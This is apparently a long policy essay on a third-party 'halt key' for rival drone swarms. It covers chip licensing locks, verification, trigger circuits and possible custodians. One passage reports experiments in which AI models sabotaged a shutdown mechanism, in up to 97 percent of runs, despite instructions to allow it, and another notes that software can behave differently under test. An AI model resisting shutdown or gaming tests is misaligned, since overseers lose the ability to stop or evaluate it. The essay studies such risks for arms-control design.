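Adding custodians would hardly reduce the risk of a failed halt. With seven custodians and a threshold of four, the risk would still be about 5.3 percent, because pressure that works on five custodians at once would presumably work on seven.

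Using different equipment would help more. Petrie recommends building several kinds of lock into each chip so that no single flaw opens them all. Custodians could buy from different suppliers for the same reason. They would also need separate sources of information. If five computers sign automatically based on data from one radar, a single false reading will produce five valid signatures.

### From data centers to drones

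Petrie's chip design shows in more detail how a renewable license could work. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling an operation the chip needs. When the power comes on, a block has an allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip's use, who signs a license valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

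An old license is useless because the block will almost certainly never generate the same random number again. To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

So far, the halt key exists only as a design. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates methods of halting AI by how close they are to use. It rates controls on a whole data center high and controls built into the chip low, and the low rating means that no working prototypes exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and concludes that those most needed for verifying treaties are the least mature. It cites an estimate that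 controls on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide use.

A halt key would be harder to enforce on drones than on a data center, which stays in one place where inspectors can visit it. If the locks on a data center's chips fail, the authorities can cut off its electricity. Drones move, carry their own power, and operate where an enemy is trying to block their signals.

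Data centers also have more time. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that operators can repair a broken connection or bring new licenses on a storage device. A license of that length would be useless in a ninety-second battle. The owner of a data center loses computing time during an interruption, but a navy may lose a ship. The rule that a chip starts with no allowance would also be awkward in combat, because a drone that restarted after a power failure would be unable to fire until it received a new license.

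The likely opponent also differs, since Petrie's design is meant mainly to stop a secret private project with a budget of around a billion dollars. Resisting a state that openly attacks chips in its possession is a more ambitious goal, but in the strait the design would normally have to meet it. A small drone can also probably fly and aim with an ordinary processor that has no lock, whereas an AI company would struggle to replace its best chips.

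### Will the other side's drones obey?

The hardest part is proving that a drone will carry out a valid order. A's government will want this proof for B's drones, but B won't want to reveal how they work.

The custodian could ask B to fly a few drones, then send them a halt. If the drones held fire, A would know that they obeyed that day. But software can behave differently when it recognizes a test, as it did in the diesel cars Volkswagen programmed to cheat on emissions tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against relying on current tests to show that an AI system will abide by an agreement, partly because those tests can't assess what the system is inclined to do.

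Inspectors could read the software instead, but they might miss a hidden instruction to ignore the halt in wartime. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) addressed a similar problem. They judged it "virtually impossible" to verify that a remotely controlled weapon's software contains no secret option to choose its own targets, and thought states would find the attempt far too intrusive.

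Older arms treaties were easier to verify because inspectors could measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can check such measurements against objective standards, while no comparable method can detect harmful behavior in an AI system in advance. Inspection can also reveal too much. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an ideal check would reveal only whether a state was complying. In practice, checking that an army does not use one kind of weapon may show which others it uses.

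Cryptography can hide some of this. In remote attestation, a protected part of the drone calculates a fingerprint of the installed software, signs it and sends it to the custodian, who compares it with the fingerprint of an approved version. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes versions for whole swarms. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful to A. But someone still has to examine the approved version, and the fingerprint does not cover a second computer hidden elsewhere in the drone. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists ways to defeat attestation, such as replaying an old answer, and calls for more research on methods that work for large fleets.

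Zero-knowledge proofs, which Perry and Zhukov proposed for warhead records, might one day show that a drone's software follows a rule without revealing the software. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier work applying one common type of these proofs to AI models did not keep the models' architecture secret. A proof about a calculation also would not show that the computer doing it controlled the gun.

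### A separate lock on the trigger

It may be easier to design a halt key that does not depend on the drone's AI at all. Perez describes experiments in which AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 percent of runs for some models, even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when this instruction was in the standing rules that rank above a user's requests. These were artificial tests of language models, and the rate was about 16 percent in a set of more realistic, harmless scenarios. The software in a small drone may also be too simple to resist a shutdown. Still, Perez reasonably concludes that a stop must rely on controls the AI cannot alter or get around.

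In a drone, such a control could be a small circuit between the computer and the weapon. The computer could aim at anything, but the weapon would fire only if the circuit was closed, and a valid halt order would open it. The custodian would inspect this circuit and the wiring around it but would not need to see the targeting software, which would greatly reduce what B had to reveal. The circuit would work less well for a drone that attacks by crashing into its target, because such a drone has no separate trigger and the halt would have to take over its steering.

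A and B would also have to trust the circuit. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification. The device would hold both processors in protective enclosures, perhaps one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. This would make it hard for either bloc to hide a way around the rules. But if a weapon locked whenever the outputs differed, A could disarm B's drones by making the processor it built malfunction. If the drones kept firing instead, B could defeat the halt by making its own processor malfunction.

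Manufacturing checks that suit chips would also be too weak for drones. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one device in a thousand, which would have a 63 percent chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 altered devices. A small fleet would need checks on a far larger share, such as the 20 drones in 500 suggested for checking seals.

Even a perfect circuit would be of little use if B could replace it on the first day of a war. Petrie and colleagues say that preventing this, and verifying that nobody can do it, is "a very difficult problem". They describe enclosures that wipe a chip's secrets or destroy the chip when someone breaks in, but B could still discard the protected chip and install an ordinary one. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, rather than make it impossible. That may be enough for a data center, but in the strait the custodian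 might not find the broken seal until after the battle.

Aarne and Petrie think such checks could still be stable if both sides want them and either can respond in kind when the other stops cooperating. This is more plausible over months of inspections than during a clash, when the side that removed its circuits first would have the advantage. Aarne and Petrie describe using their devices to bind military systems as "still quite speculative". Patell and Guest also describe "active shields", constraints built into weapons that would physically prevent a first strike, as "speculative".

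A recorder could at least establish afterward who had disobeyed. Gubrud and Altmann propose a "glass box", named for its hardware and software being open to everyone, to show that a human had ordered each attack. One box at the operator's console would record the time of the order and a digital fingerprint of the data behind it, and another on the weapon would record when the weapon fired. The state would keep the data, and a treaty organization would collect only the fingerprints. If someone questioned an attack, the state could release its records, and the fingerprints would show whether it had changed them.

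In the strait, the same box could record when a halt order arrived and whether the drone fired afterward. If the box sank, the custodian would have only the fingerprints the drone had already transmitted.

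## Who could hold the key?

Even if the lock works, A and B have to choose an outsider to sign order 58. They could ask the UN, a technical agency like the IAEA, a regional organization, a neutral state or a panel of several people. They could also leave the decision to a tamper-resistant device.

Each candidate has to pass five tests. It must be independent, so that neither rival can give it orders, directly or through an ally. It must keep secret both the private key and anything it learns about one fleet that would help the other. It must be fast enough for a clash that may last ninety seconds. It needs legal authority to order a stop without first asking a body where one of the rivals can block the order. Some of its power should survive if one side withdraws consent, since a government may well do so just before it attacks.

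### The Security Council

The UN Security Council has more legal authority than any other candidate, because it can issue orders that bind every UN member. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. If A or B is one of these five, or has a close ally among them, the Council cannot order a halt that A or B, whichever has that protection, opposes. States that can field large swarms are more likely than most to have a veto or a close ally with one.

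The Council is also slow. It took 109 days to express concern about North Korea's broken seals, and it was also slow to act as war approached in 1967. According to United Nations (1967) reports, Secretary-General U Thant warned the Council on May 19 of an "extremely menacing" situation between Israel and its Arab neighbors. The Council did not meet until May 24 and took no action that day, and war began on June 5.

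It could do better by authorizing somebody else in advance to halt both swarms whenever an agreed trigger occurred. The permanent members would have to agree only once, in peacetime. If the authorization had no expiry date, ending it would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The veto would then protect the key, at least on paper, though A and B might hesitate to accept a power that neither could cancel.

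### The Secretary-General in May 1967

The Secretary-General can decide in an afternoon, as Thant did on May 18, 1967, when he chose to withdraw the UN Emergency Force. The force had about 3,400 men and had stood between Egypt and Israel for more than ten years. It was stationed only on the Egyptian side, because Israel had refused to have it.

At 10 p.m. Gaza time on May 16, an Egyptian officer handed the force's commander a letter asking him to withdraw his troops from the border posts. The commander replied that he took such orders only from the Secretary-General. In New York, Thant told Egypt's ambassador that he would treat a request for even a temporary withdrawal from the line as a request for the force to leave altogether, because it could not step aside to let the two sides resume fighting. Over the next two days, Egyptian soldiers took over observation posts and forced out the force's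 sentries, who had no mandate to resist.

Egypt's formal request reached Thant at noon on May 18, New York time. He met an advisory committee of governments at five and accepted the request at about seven. Four days later Egypt announced a blockade of the Strait of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Most of the UN troops were still waiting to leave when the war started, and fifteen of them died in it.

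Critics called the decision hasty. Thant answered that the force had entered Egypt with Egypt's consent and could stay only as long as that consent lasted. Two of the governments that supplied troops had also quickly told him they would pull out, and he could not have kept the rest supplied against Egypt's will. He would have needed the votes of 82 members to put the matter before the General Assembly session then under way. He was defending his own conduct, but the sequence of events supports his main point. The force had worked because Egyptian troops voluntarily stayed out of a strip along the border, and it became useless when they moved in, before the formal request arrived. A slower answer might have given diplomats a few more days, but it would not have restored the buffer.

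Egypt had promised in 1956 to be guided "in good faith" by its acceptance of the General Assembly resolution that set up the force. Thant reminded Egypt's ambassador of this on May 17, without effect. Israel argued that Egypt alone should not be able to end the force, and claimed a say in the decision. But when Thant suggested stationing the force on Israel's side instead, Israel's ambassador called the idea entirely unacceptable.

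A and B could avoid this one-sided dependence in the strait by putting the custodian's radar and transmitters on both shores, or in a third country. A Secretary-General with a halt key would also have no soldiers for either side to expel. But A could order its technicians to take the receivers out of its drones. The key would then be as useless as the observation posts were once Egyptian troops reached the line.

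His independence is limited too. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, so any permanent member can block a candidate or a second term. A Secretary-General who stopped a permanent member's drones during a battle might be risking his job. Critics thought seven hours was reckless in 1967, but the ninety-second clash would leave him far less time, so he would have to hand the decision to a duty officer or a computer.

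### Spies among the inspectors

UN bodies often borrow their technical experts from governments. UNSCOM, the commission the Security Council created to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, did so with damaging results.

UNSCOM used cameras in a monitoring system that grew to cover more than 300 Iraqi sites. For three years, its inspectors drove to the sites to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who installed the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Some of the stations were near important points in Iraq's military network, and most of the intercepted traffic had nothing to do with forbidden weapons.

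Washington told neither Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, nor his Australian successor, although the CIA reportedly informed their American deputy. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge, who said very little about his work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and thought it worth taking, partly because discovery seemed unlikely.

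The evidence for the hidden antennas comes from documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. The US government would neither confirm nor deny it. But the government had already confirmed a separate operation, known to UNSCOM's leaders, that intercepted the radio traffic of Iraqi security services to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. American intelligence therefore did work through the inspectors, though the antennas are less certain.

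Former inspectors told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that intercepts and other data from covert operations with the UN teams had helped American and British bombers target Saddam Hussein's suspected hideouts in December 1998. Iraq banned inspections after that bombing. The Arms Control Association wrote that the first press reports of spying may have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Iraq's experience is a precedent for Iran's present fear that inspectors at its bombed sites would help someone plan the next strike.

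A UN panel recommended in March 1999 that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they presumably knew how much the inspectors depended on loaned experts. Hans Blix, who led the next group of UN inspectors, said he would give intelligence agencies no direct help or information that could compromise his teams. That rule is sensible, but it cannot stop an employee who secretly works for someone else from passing on information.

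A custodian in the strait would face the same temptation more strongly, because it would need radar and radio relays close to two fleets, where an intelligence service would most like to have antennas. If the custodian borrowed its engineers from a country friendly to A, B would want to take every relay apart. Iraq was able to do that with its inspectors' equipment and, if Gellman's sources are right, found nothing.

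### What a technical agency can and cannot do

The IAEA separates finding facts from deciding what to do about them. Its inspectors report whether a seal is intact, and governments on its board and in the Security Council argue about the response. The agency also has permanent staff, its own laboratories and long practice in handling confidential data.

A and B could set up a similar agency for their drones and have it determine only whether the agreed trigger had occurred. If it had, the agency's computer would sign the automatic five-minute halt. The agency would not have to decide who started the clash or who deserved to win, so neither side would gain much by lobbying it. But both would have a reason to attack its sensors or learn exactly how to trigger them.

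The IAEA could not simply take this on, because its statute concerns nuclear energy and it has no power to stop anything. When North Korea cut the seals and when Iran closed its bombed sites, the agency could only report that it no longer knew what was happening. A new treaty could give a drone agency more power, but that agency would depend just as heavily on access, because someone would have to keep checking that the receivers were still in the drones.

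It would also have to work near a front line, as the OSCE did in Ukraine, instead of in a quiet fuel store.

### The OSCE under jamming

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. In March 2014, at Ukraine's request, all 57 agreed to send unarmed civilian monitors there. A war between the government and Russian-backed separatists soon broke out in the east, and the monitors spent the next eight years reporting on its ceasefires.

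OSCE's *Chairman-in-Office and Secretary General expressed regret that no consensus reached on extension* (2022) reports that the mission had a staff of 1,291 and that it carried out nearly 18,000 patrols in 2021. That year the mission also helped arrange close to 400 "windows of silence", small local pauses in which workers could repair water, gas and power lines. The monitors had to persuade both sides to agree to each one.

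The mission flew long-range drones over both sides of the front from October 2014, much as a halt-key custodian might watch the strait. The drones met probable jamming 33 times in the two weeks from January 25, 2021, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM's freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021). They also came under small-arms fire three times in areas outside government control and once in a government-held area. Monitors on the ground faced 22 restrictions on their movement in the same two weeks, all but one outside government control.

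On April 6, 2021, for the first time, jamming kept one of the OSCE mission's long-range drones from taking off. OSCE's *Spot Report 6/2021* (2021) records interference with satellite navigation on 62.5 percent of long-range flights over the previous two months. In each case the source could have been anywhere within tens of kilometers. The drones' base was about 25 kilometers from the front, so a jammer that affected them there might have been on either side of it. In June the mission lost a long-range drone as it tried to land amid jamming (OSCE, 2021). Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE mission concerned about attacks on its drones in Donbas* reports that, after two others were shot down, the mission's deputy head said the sides were not yet able or willing to accept the help they needed.

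This is discouraging for any scheme in which the custodian punishes the side that jams. The OSCE often could not name the culprit, even with eyewitnesses, cameras and years of experience on the same front, and a custodian in the strait would have only seconds to do so.

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 stopped the monitoring, and by March 7 the mission had evacuated its international staff. Its annual mandate expired on March 31 because renewal required consensus and Russia refused (Liechtenstein, *Russia blocks mandate extension of OSCE monitoring mission to Ukraine*, 2022). Ukraine wanted the mission to stay, and Norway's ambassador spoke that day of "overwhelming support" for it (Norway, *On the extension of the mandate of the Special Monitoring Mission*, 2022). The OSCE then began to close the mission, saying that Russia's position left no choice.

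In 1967 the host country removed the custodian over its rival's objections, whereas in 2022 the invader, Russia, ended the OSCE mission over the host's objections. Russia only had to withhold its agreement, because under the OSCE's rules the mandate lapsed unless every member state renewed it. If the mandate had continued until all 57 states agreed to end it, the mission would have survived legally, but its monitors would still have been gone from the front.

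Three Ukrainian employees left behind by the closure were still in custody in February 2026, when the OSCE's secretary general asked in Moscow for their release. The authorities had arrested them on espionage charges in 2022. Vindobona's *Swiss Mission for Peace* (2026) reports that the OSCE also offered to help monitor any future ceasefire. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, described the OSCE as in "deep crisis", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland and Russia clash on value of OSCE*. The OSCE would be a poor holder of a key to Russian weapons in any case, because Russia could veto the mandate and the 43 or so governments with monitors on the ground could all learn what those monitors saw.

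### Can a neutral state keep a secret?

A neutral state can decide without asking 56 other governments, and it can agree by treaty to hold a key for as long as A and B wish. Switzerland is the usual example, and its record shows two ways a neutral state can lose trust.

For decades Crypto AG, a company in Zug, Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries. Swissinfo writes that it did business "under the guise of Swiss neutrality". The CIA and Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company and could read what its customers encrypted.

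The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee found that Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who owned Crypto AG, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The service used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages but did not inform the responsible minister. SecurityWeek reported that the government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019. The committee still held the government partly responsible because the company had exported weakened machines for years.

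The affair does not show that the Swiss cabinet set out to deceive Crypto's customers. A and B might find the committee's account more worrying than deliberate deception, because it means that a neutral government can be honest and still not know what a company on its territory, or its own intelligence service, is doing. The flaw in Crypto's cipher machines let the company's secret owners read messages, and a similar flaw in a signing machine might let such owners forge a halt, which could make B lose a battle. Before accepting any neutral as custodian, both sides would want to examine its equipment themselves and choose the supplier together.

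The countries that had bought the machines said little in public. Swissinfo suggests that complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence. After the affair, Switzerland continued to work as a "protecting power", a state that looks after one country's interests in another when the two have broken off relations. This work includes delivering messages between the two governments, which evidently requires less trust than encrypting them. RFE/RL reported in August 2022 that Switzerland's mandates included American interests in Iran, Iranian interests in Saudi Arabia, and Russian and Georgian interests in each other's countries.

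### Who decides that Switzerland is neutral?

That same month Ukraine asked Switzerland to represent its interests in Moscow as well. The two countries had worked out a mandate, but it needed Russia's approval, which the Russian foreign ministry refused on August 11, DW's *Moscow* (2022) reported. A spokesman said Switzerland had "lost its status of a neutral state" by joining Western sanctions, according to Swissinfo's *Russia says Switzerland cannot represent its interests in Ukraine*. Switzerland was already representing Russia's interests in Georgia, so Moscow was judging Swiss neutrality separately for each dispute.

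Russian officials have since gone further. In August 2026 Russia's ambassador in Bern said his country's trust in Switzerland as a place for important political contacts was almost exhausted, according to *Kremlinul nu mai vrea negocieri de pace în Elveția*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko said that almost nothing was left of traditional Swiss neutrality and that Switzerland's leaders were turning the country into at least an associate of NATO, the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva reported.

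On September 27, 2026, Swiss voters rejected an initiative that would have met the complaint. It would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution and, with narrow exceptions, banned Switzerland from imposing sanctions that the UN had not approved. The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin* reported that Moscow had urged the Swiss to vote for it. More than 70 percent of voters and every canton opposed it, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said that Switzerland would remain neutral and keep deciding on sanctions case by case.

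That flexibility may serve Switzerland well, but it is a drawback in a key-holder. If Switzerland held the key for A and B, and A invaded a third country, Switzerland might join sanctions against A, and A would then say that the custodian had taken sides. A strict constitutional ban on such sanctions would prevent that dispute. But B might distrust a form of neutrality that A had campaigned for, and could reasonably ask whether refusing to penalize an invasion was neutral or simply helped the invader.

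Rivals still accept go-betweens for smaller tasks. Russian and Ukrainian delegations met in Istanbul in 2025 and in Abu Dhabi early in 2026. The United States initiated the Abu Dhabi talks and mediated another meeting in Geneva on February 17 and 18, 2026. Switzerland hosted the Geneva meeting but did not take part in the negotiations, according to Antena 3. Oman passed messages between the United States and Iran in 2025, and Qatar was trying to revive their talks in December 2026.

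Few of these go-betweens are strictly neutral. Turkey belongs to NATO and has sold armed drones to Ukraine, Qatar hosts a large American air base, and the United States armed Ukraine. Both sides accepted them because they had influence or access that both wanted, and because either side could leave at any time. A delegation that distrusts its host risks little more than a wasted trip, but a navy that misjudges the holder of a halt key may lose a fleet. A and B might start their search with these go-betweens, but they may not find anyone to whom both would give the key.

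### Khrushchev's troika and a better panel

If no single person is neutral enough, each rival can send its own representative. In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, communist and nonaligned countries, who would act only by agreement. He accused Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld of favoring the West during the crisis in the Congo, and later told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men.

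The plan became known as the "troika", after a Russian sled or carriage drawn by three horses. It failed, largely because any one of the three officials could have paralyzed the UN's administration. After Hammarskjöld died in 1961, the UN again chose a single secretary-general, U Thant.

A troika might suit a permission key, since one refusal would keep both swarms from firing. It would not work for a halt key, because the winning side's representative could refuse and let the battle continue. Korea's evenly split commission showed how easily two members friendly to one side could block a true finding.

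A and B would do better with a panel of five, made up of one nominee from each side and three outsiders whom both accept. Any three members could order a halt, so the winning side's nominee could not block one alone. A's nominee would have to persuade two others to obtain a false halt. If A recalled its nominee just before an attack, the other four could still act, whereas the Korean commission needed equal numbers from each pair to be present.

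The nominees would mainly be witnesses. They would see the same radar pictures and hear the same arguments as the outsiders, so their governments would not have to rely on a foreigner's account of the reason for a halt. The drawback is that A's nominee would see information about B's fleet. He would also learn of order 58 a few seconds before the drones received it, in time to warn A to fire first.

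The automatic five-minute halt would reduce this second risk, because the panel would learn of the halt only afterward. The two governments would still need to find three outsiders acceptable to both, and they may not manage this if they can't agree on a single neutral country such as Switzerland.

### A device instead of a person

Petrie and colleagues doubt that all major powers would trust the same outsider, so they propose that their tamper-proof device "act as a trusted third party" instead. Its design would be open source so every state could check it. Unlike a human custodian, the device could not be bribed, taken hostage or denied entry to a country. On a drone, it would react in a fraction of a second.

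People would still have to design it, and Aarne and Petrie consider several ways for states that distrust each other to do so. One is to review an existing security chip. This might be quick, but commercial makers usually work in a hurry and guard against attackers weaker than states. Reviewers might also miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards, and Crypto AG is known to have sold its customers deliberately weakened encryption machines.

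The rivals could instead design a new device together and make their engineers justify every choice, so that nobody could easily add a part with a hidden purpose. Or each side could build the protective enclosure for the other's devices, since it would want one that the other side could not open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this swap to the processor, because a hidden flaw there could let the builder restrict the other side's chips. In the strait, that would amount to a halt key that only the builder held.

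Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would eventually have to approve the design and oversee production. They suggest placing cameras and representatives of each major bloc at every factory, and running background checks on staff for links to intelligence agencies. Finished processors would go to randomly chosen testing laboratories, and each buyer would get a random assortment of devices, so that nobody could direct a tampered batch to a particular buyer.

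This amounts to an inspectorate, so the device still depends on a third party. It is an improvement, though, because the inspectors would work before the battle, with months to check each other's findings, and neither side would have to trust a duty officer's judgment during the fighting. But UNSCOM also had time, and Iraqi technicians could examine its relays.

Someone must also control software updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might have to install new software every three months or so, or stop working. Whoever signs the updates could then ground both fleets within about three months by withholding them. If A and B both had to sign, either could ground all the drones by refusing. If the device never needed updates, neither could do that, but a flaw that one side had found and kept secret might never be repaired.

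The device would have no legal authority of its own, so A and B would need a treaty accepting its halts in advance. It would also rely on someone's radar to detect the start of a clash, and it could not judge a case that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen.

No candidate passes all five tests. The most plausible arrangement would divide the work, with devices carrying out a short automatic halt, a mixed panel deciding whether to extend it, and an agency with its own staff inspecting the receivers on both shores. The ratings in the table are judgments about the strait and assume that A and B have signed a treaty naming the holder.

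| Candidate | Independence | Secrets | Speed | Legal authority | If one side withdraws consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Poor if a rival or its ally has a veto | Poor, since 15 governments take part | Days or months | Strong, if no one vetoes | An open-ended resolution stays in force, but states may ignore it |
| Secretary-General | Fair, though permanent members can block his appointment | Fair with his own staff, poor with borrowed experts | Hours, or minutes through a duty officer | Only what the treaty or the Council gives him | Poor, as in Egypt in 1967 |
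| New technical agency | Good if it hires and equips itself | Fair, with spies a constant risk | Seconds with an automatic trigger | Limited to the agreed trigger | Poor, because it loses access to the receivers |
| Regional body like the OSCE | Poor if the rivals are members | Poor, since many governments supply the staff | Days or more if it needs consensus | Weak, usually only to observe | Poor if the mandate needs regular renewal by consensus |
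| Neutral state | Depends on the rivals and the quarrel | Uncertain after Crypto AG | Minutes | Good under the treaty | Fair, since it keeps the key but may lose access |
| Mixed panel of five | Good if the three outsiders are independent | Poor, because the nominees see both sides' data | Minutes | Good under the treaty | Fair, because four members can still act |
| Tamper-resistant device | Good if both sides trust its makers | Good unless it has a hidden flaw | About a second once sensors report a clash | Limited to cases the treaty foresees | Fair until the owner removes it |

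## Would rival states agree to it, and keep to it?

A and B would have to sign a treaty before any device, panel or inspectorate could stop their drones. They would also have to keep to it during a clash, when one of them might be winning.

### What states have proposed

From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, drafted "elements" of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of December 18, comes closest to a halt key where it says states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner" or can destroy or disable themselves. But each state would do this for its own weapons. The draft gives outsiders no part in the decision and does not provide for two states' weapons to stop together.

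The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized the agreed elements the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a description of the weapons, the application of the laws of war, human judgment and control, ways to reduce risk, and responsibility for what the weapons do. He did not mention a custodian or a shared stop order.

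Campaigners for stricter rules have not asked for a third-party-held key either. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) called for the same ban and for a binding treaty negotiated within a year. Both papers focus mainly on protecting people from the weapons, and an outsider's key would do little for a civilian in the path of a drone working as its owner intended.

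Several governments object to much milder limits, such as treaty rules on how their own officers control a weapon, so they are very unlikely to let a foreigner switch one off. Russia told the September meeting that states should decide for themselves how humans control these weapons, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Turkey said, in a statement recorded by the United Nations, that the report's references to control did not require constant direct human control. The chair said he had cut one paragraph to its essence to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

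The final report also dropped references to predictability, reliability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening of the text to Russia, the United States and others. Some of the resistance may have been to the wording, since the chair had noted that some delegations did not accept certain terms as agreed legal language. Still, states have just declined to promise reliability in general terms, and A and B would need to convince each other that their drones would reliably obey a halt.

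Before the Review Conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. The proposal failed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and the conference agreed to two years of talks instead. Someone could still propose a shared stop order in those talks, but all 128 parties would have to accept it.

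Stop Killer Robots points to a way around that rule. If a state formally proposes a new protocol and a majority of the parties agree, the UN Secretary-General has to convene a negotiating conference. The campaign counts 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument, so this route might produce a treaty, but the treaty would not help in the strait if A or B did not join.

A and B can make a treaty between themselves without anyone else's agreement. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) found through interviews with diplomats that governments weigh many options in private, although the public debate looks like a choice between negotiating a binding treaty and not negotiating one. So two governments that opposed a worldwide treaty could still want a halt key for one stretch of water, though no two have publicly said they do.

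### A direct line with no custodian

The closest two rivals have come to such an agreement is a plan to talk. After a summit in Washington, the United States announced on September 25, 2026, that it and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, and Beijing still calls it AI. The two countries also agreed to a wider dialogue about risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

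The two governments communicate directly on this channel, and each decides what to report and how to respond. Neither has to find an acceptable outsider or let anyone else give orders to its forces. This makes the channel much easier to accept than a halt key, but the channel cannot stop anything by itself.

The two sides still have much to settle. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In mid-November, EconoTimes'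 *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries' relationship can accommodate. If he is right, a shared halt key is well out of reach for them for now. But they have more reason than any other pair to worry about who leads in AI, so two smaller rivals with less at stake might go further.

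A channel and a key would work well together. In the strait, the two presidents could not finish a telephone call in ninety seconds, but they could talk during a five-minute halt. B would then have to decide whether to believe A's claim that the first shot was an accident, which A would probably make even if it were false.

### What older guarantees can tell us

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Page Fortna compared 48 ceasefires in wars between states since 1946 and found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by third parties, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all seemed to help. She argues that such terms give each side more to lose by attacking, reduce uncertainty about the other side's intentions, and keep accidents from growing into wars.

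A halt key is meant to produce the last of these effects. But the ceasefires do not show that an outsider has to have control. Korea's armistice has held for more than seventy years, even though its neutral inspectors lost most of their access within three years. The armistice also had a demilitarized zone and a joint commission.

Selection can also make strong agreements look more effective than they are, because the governments that sign them may be the ones that already want peace. In a hypothetical set of 100 ceasefires, half are between exhausted enemies, whose peace lasts 80 percent of the time, and half are between bitter ones, whose peace lasts 40 percent of the time, whatever the terms of the agreement. If 40 of the exhausted pairs and 10 of the bitter ones sign strong agreements, peace will last in 36 of these 50 cases, or 72 percent. It will last in only 24 of the other 50, or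 48 percent. Strong terms would appear to add 24 percentage points, but the whole difference would come from which pairs signed them.

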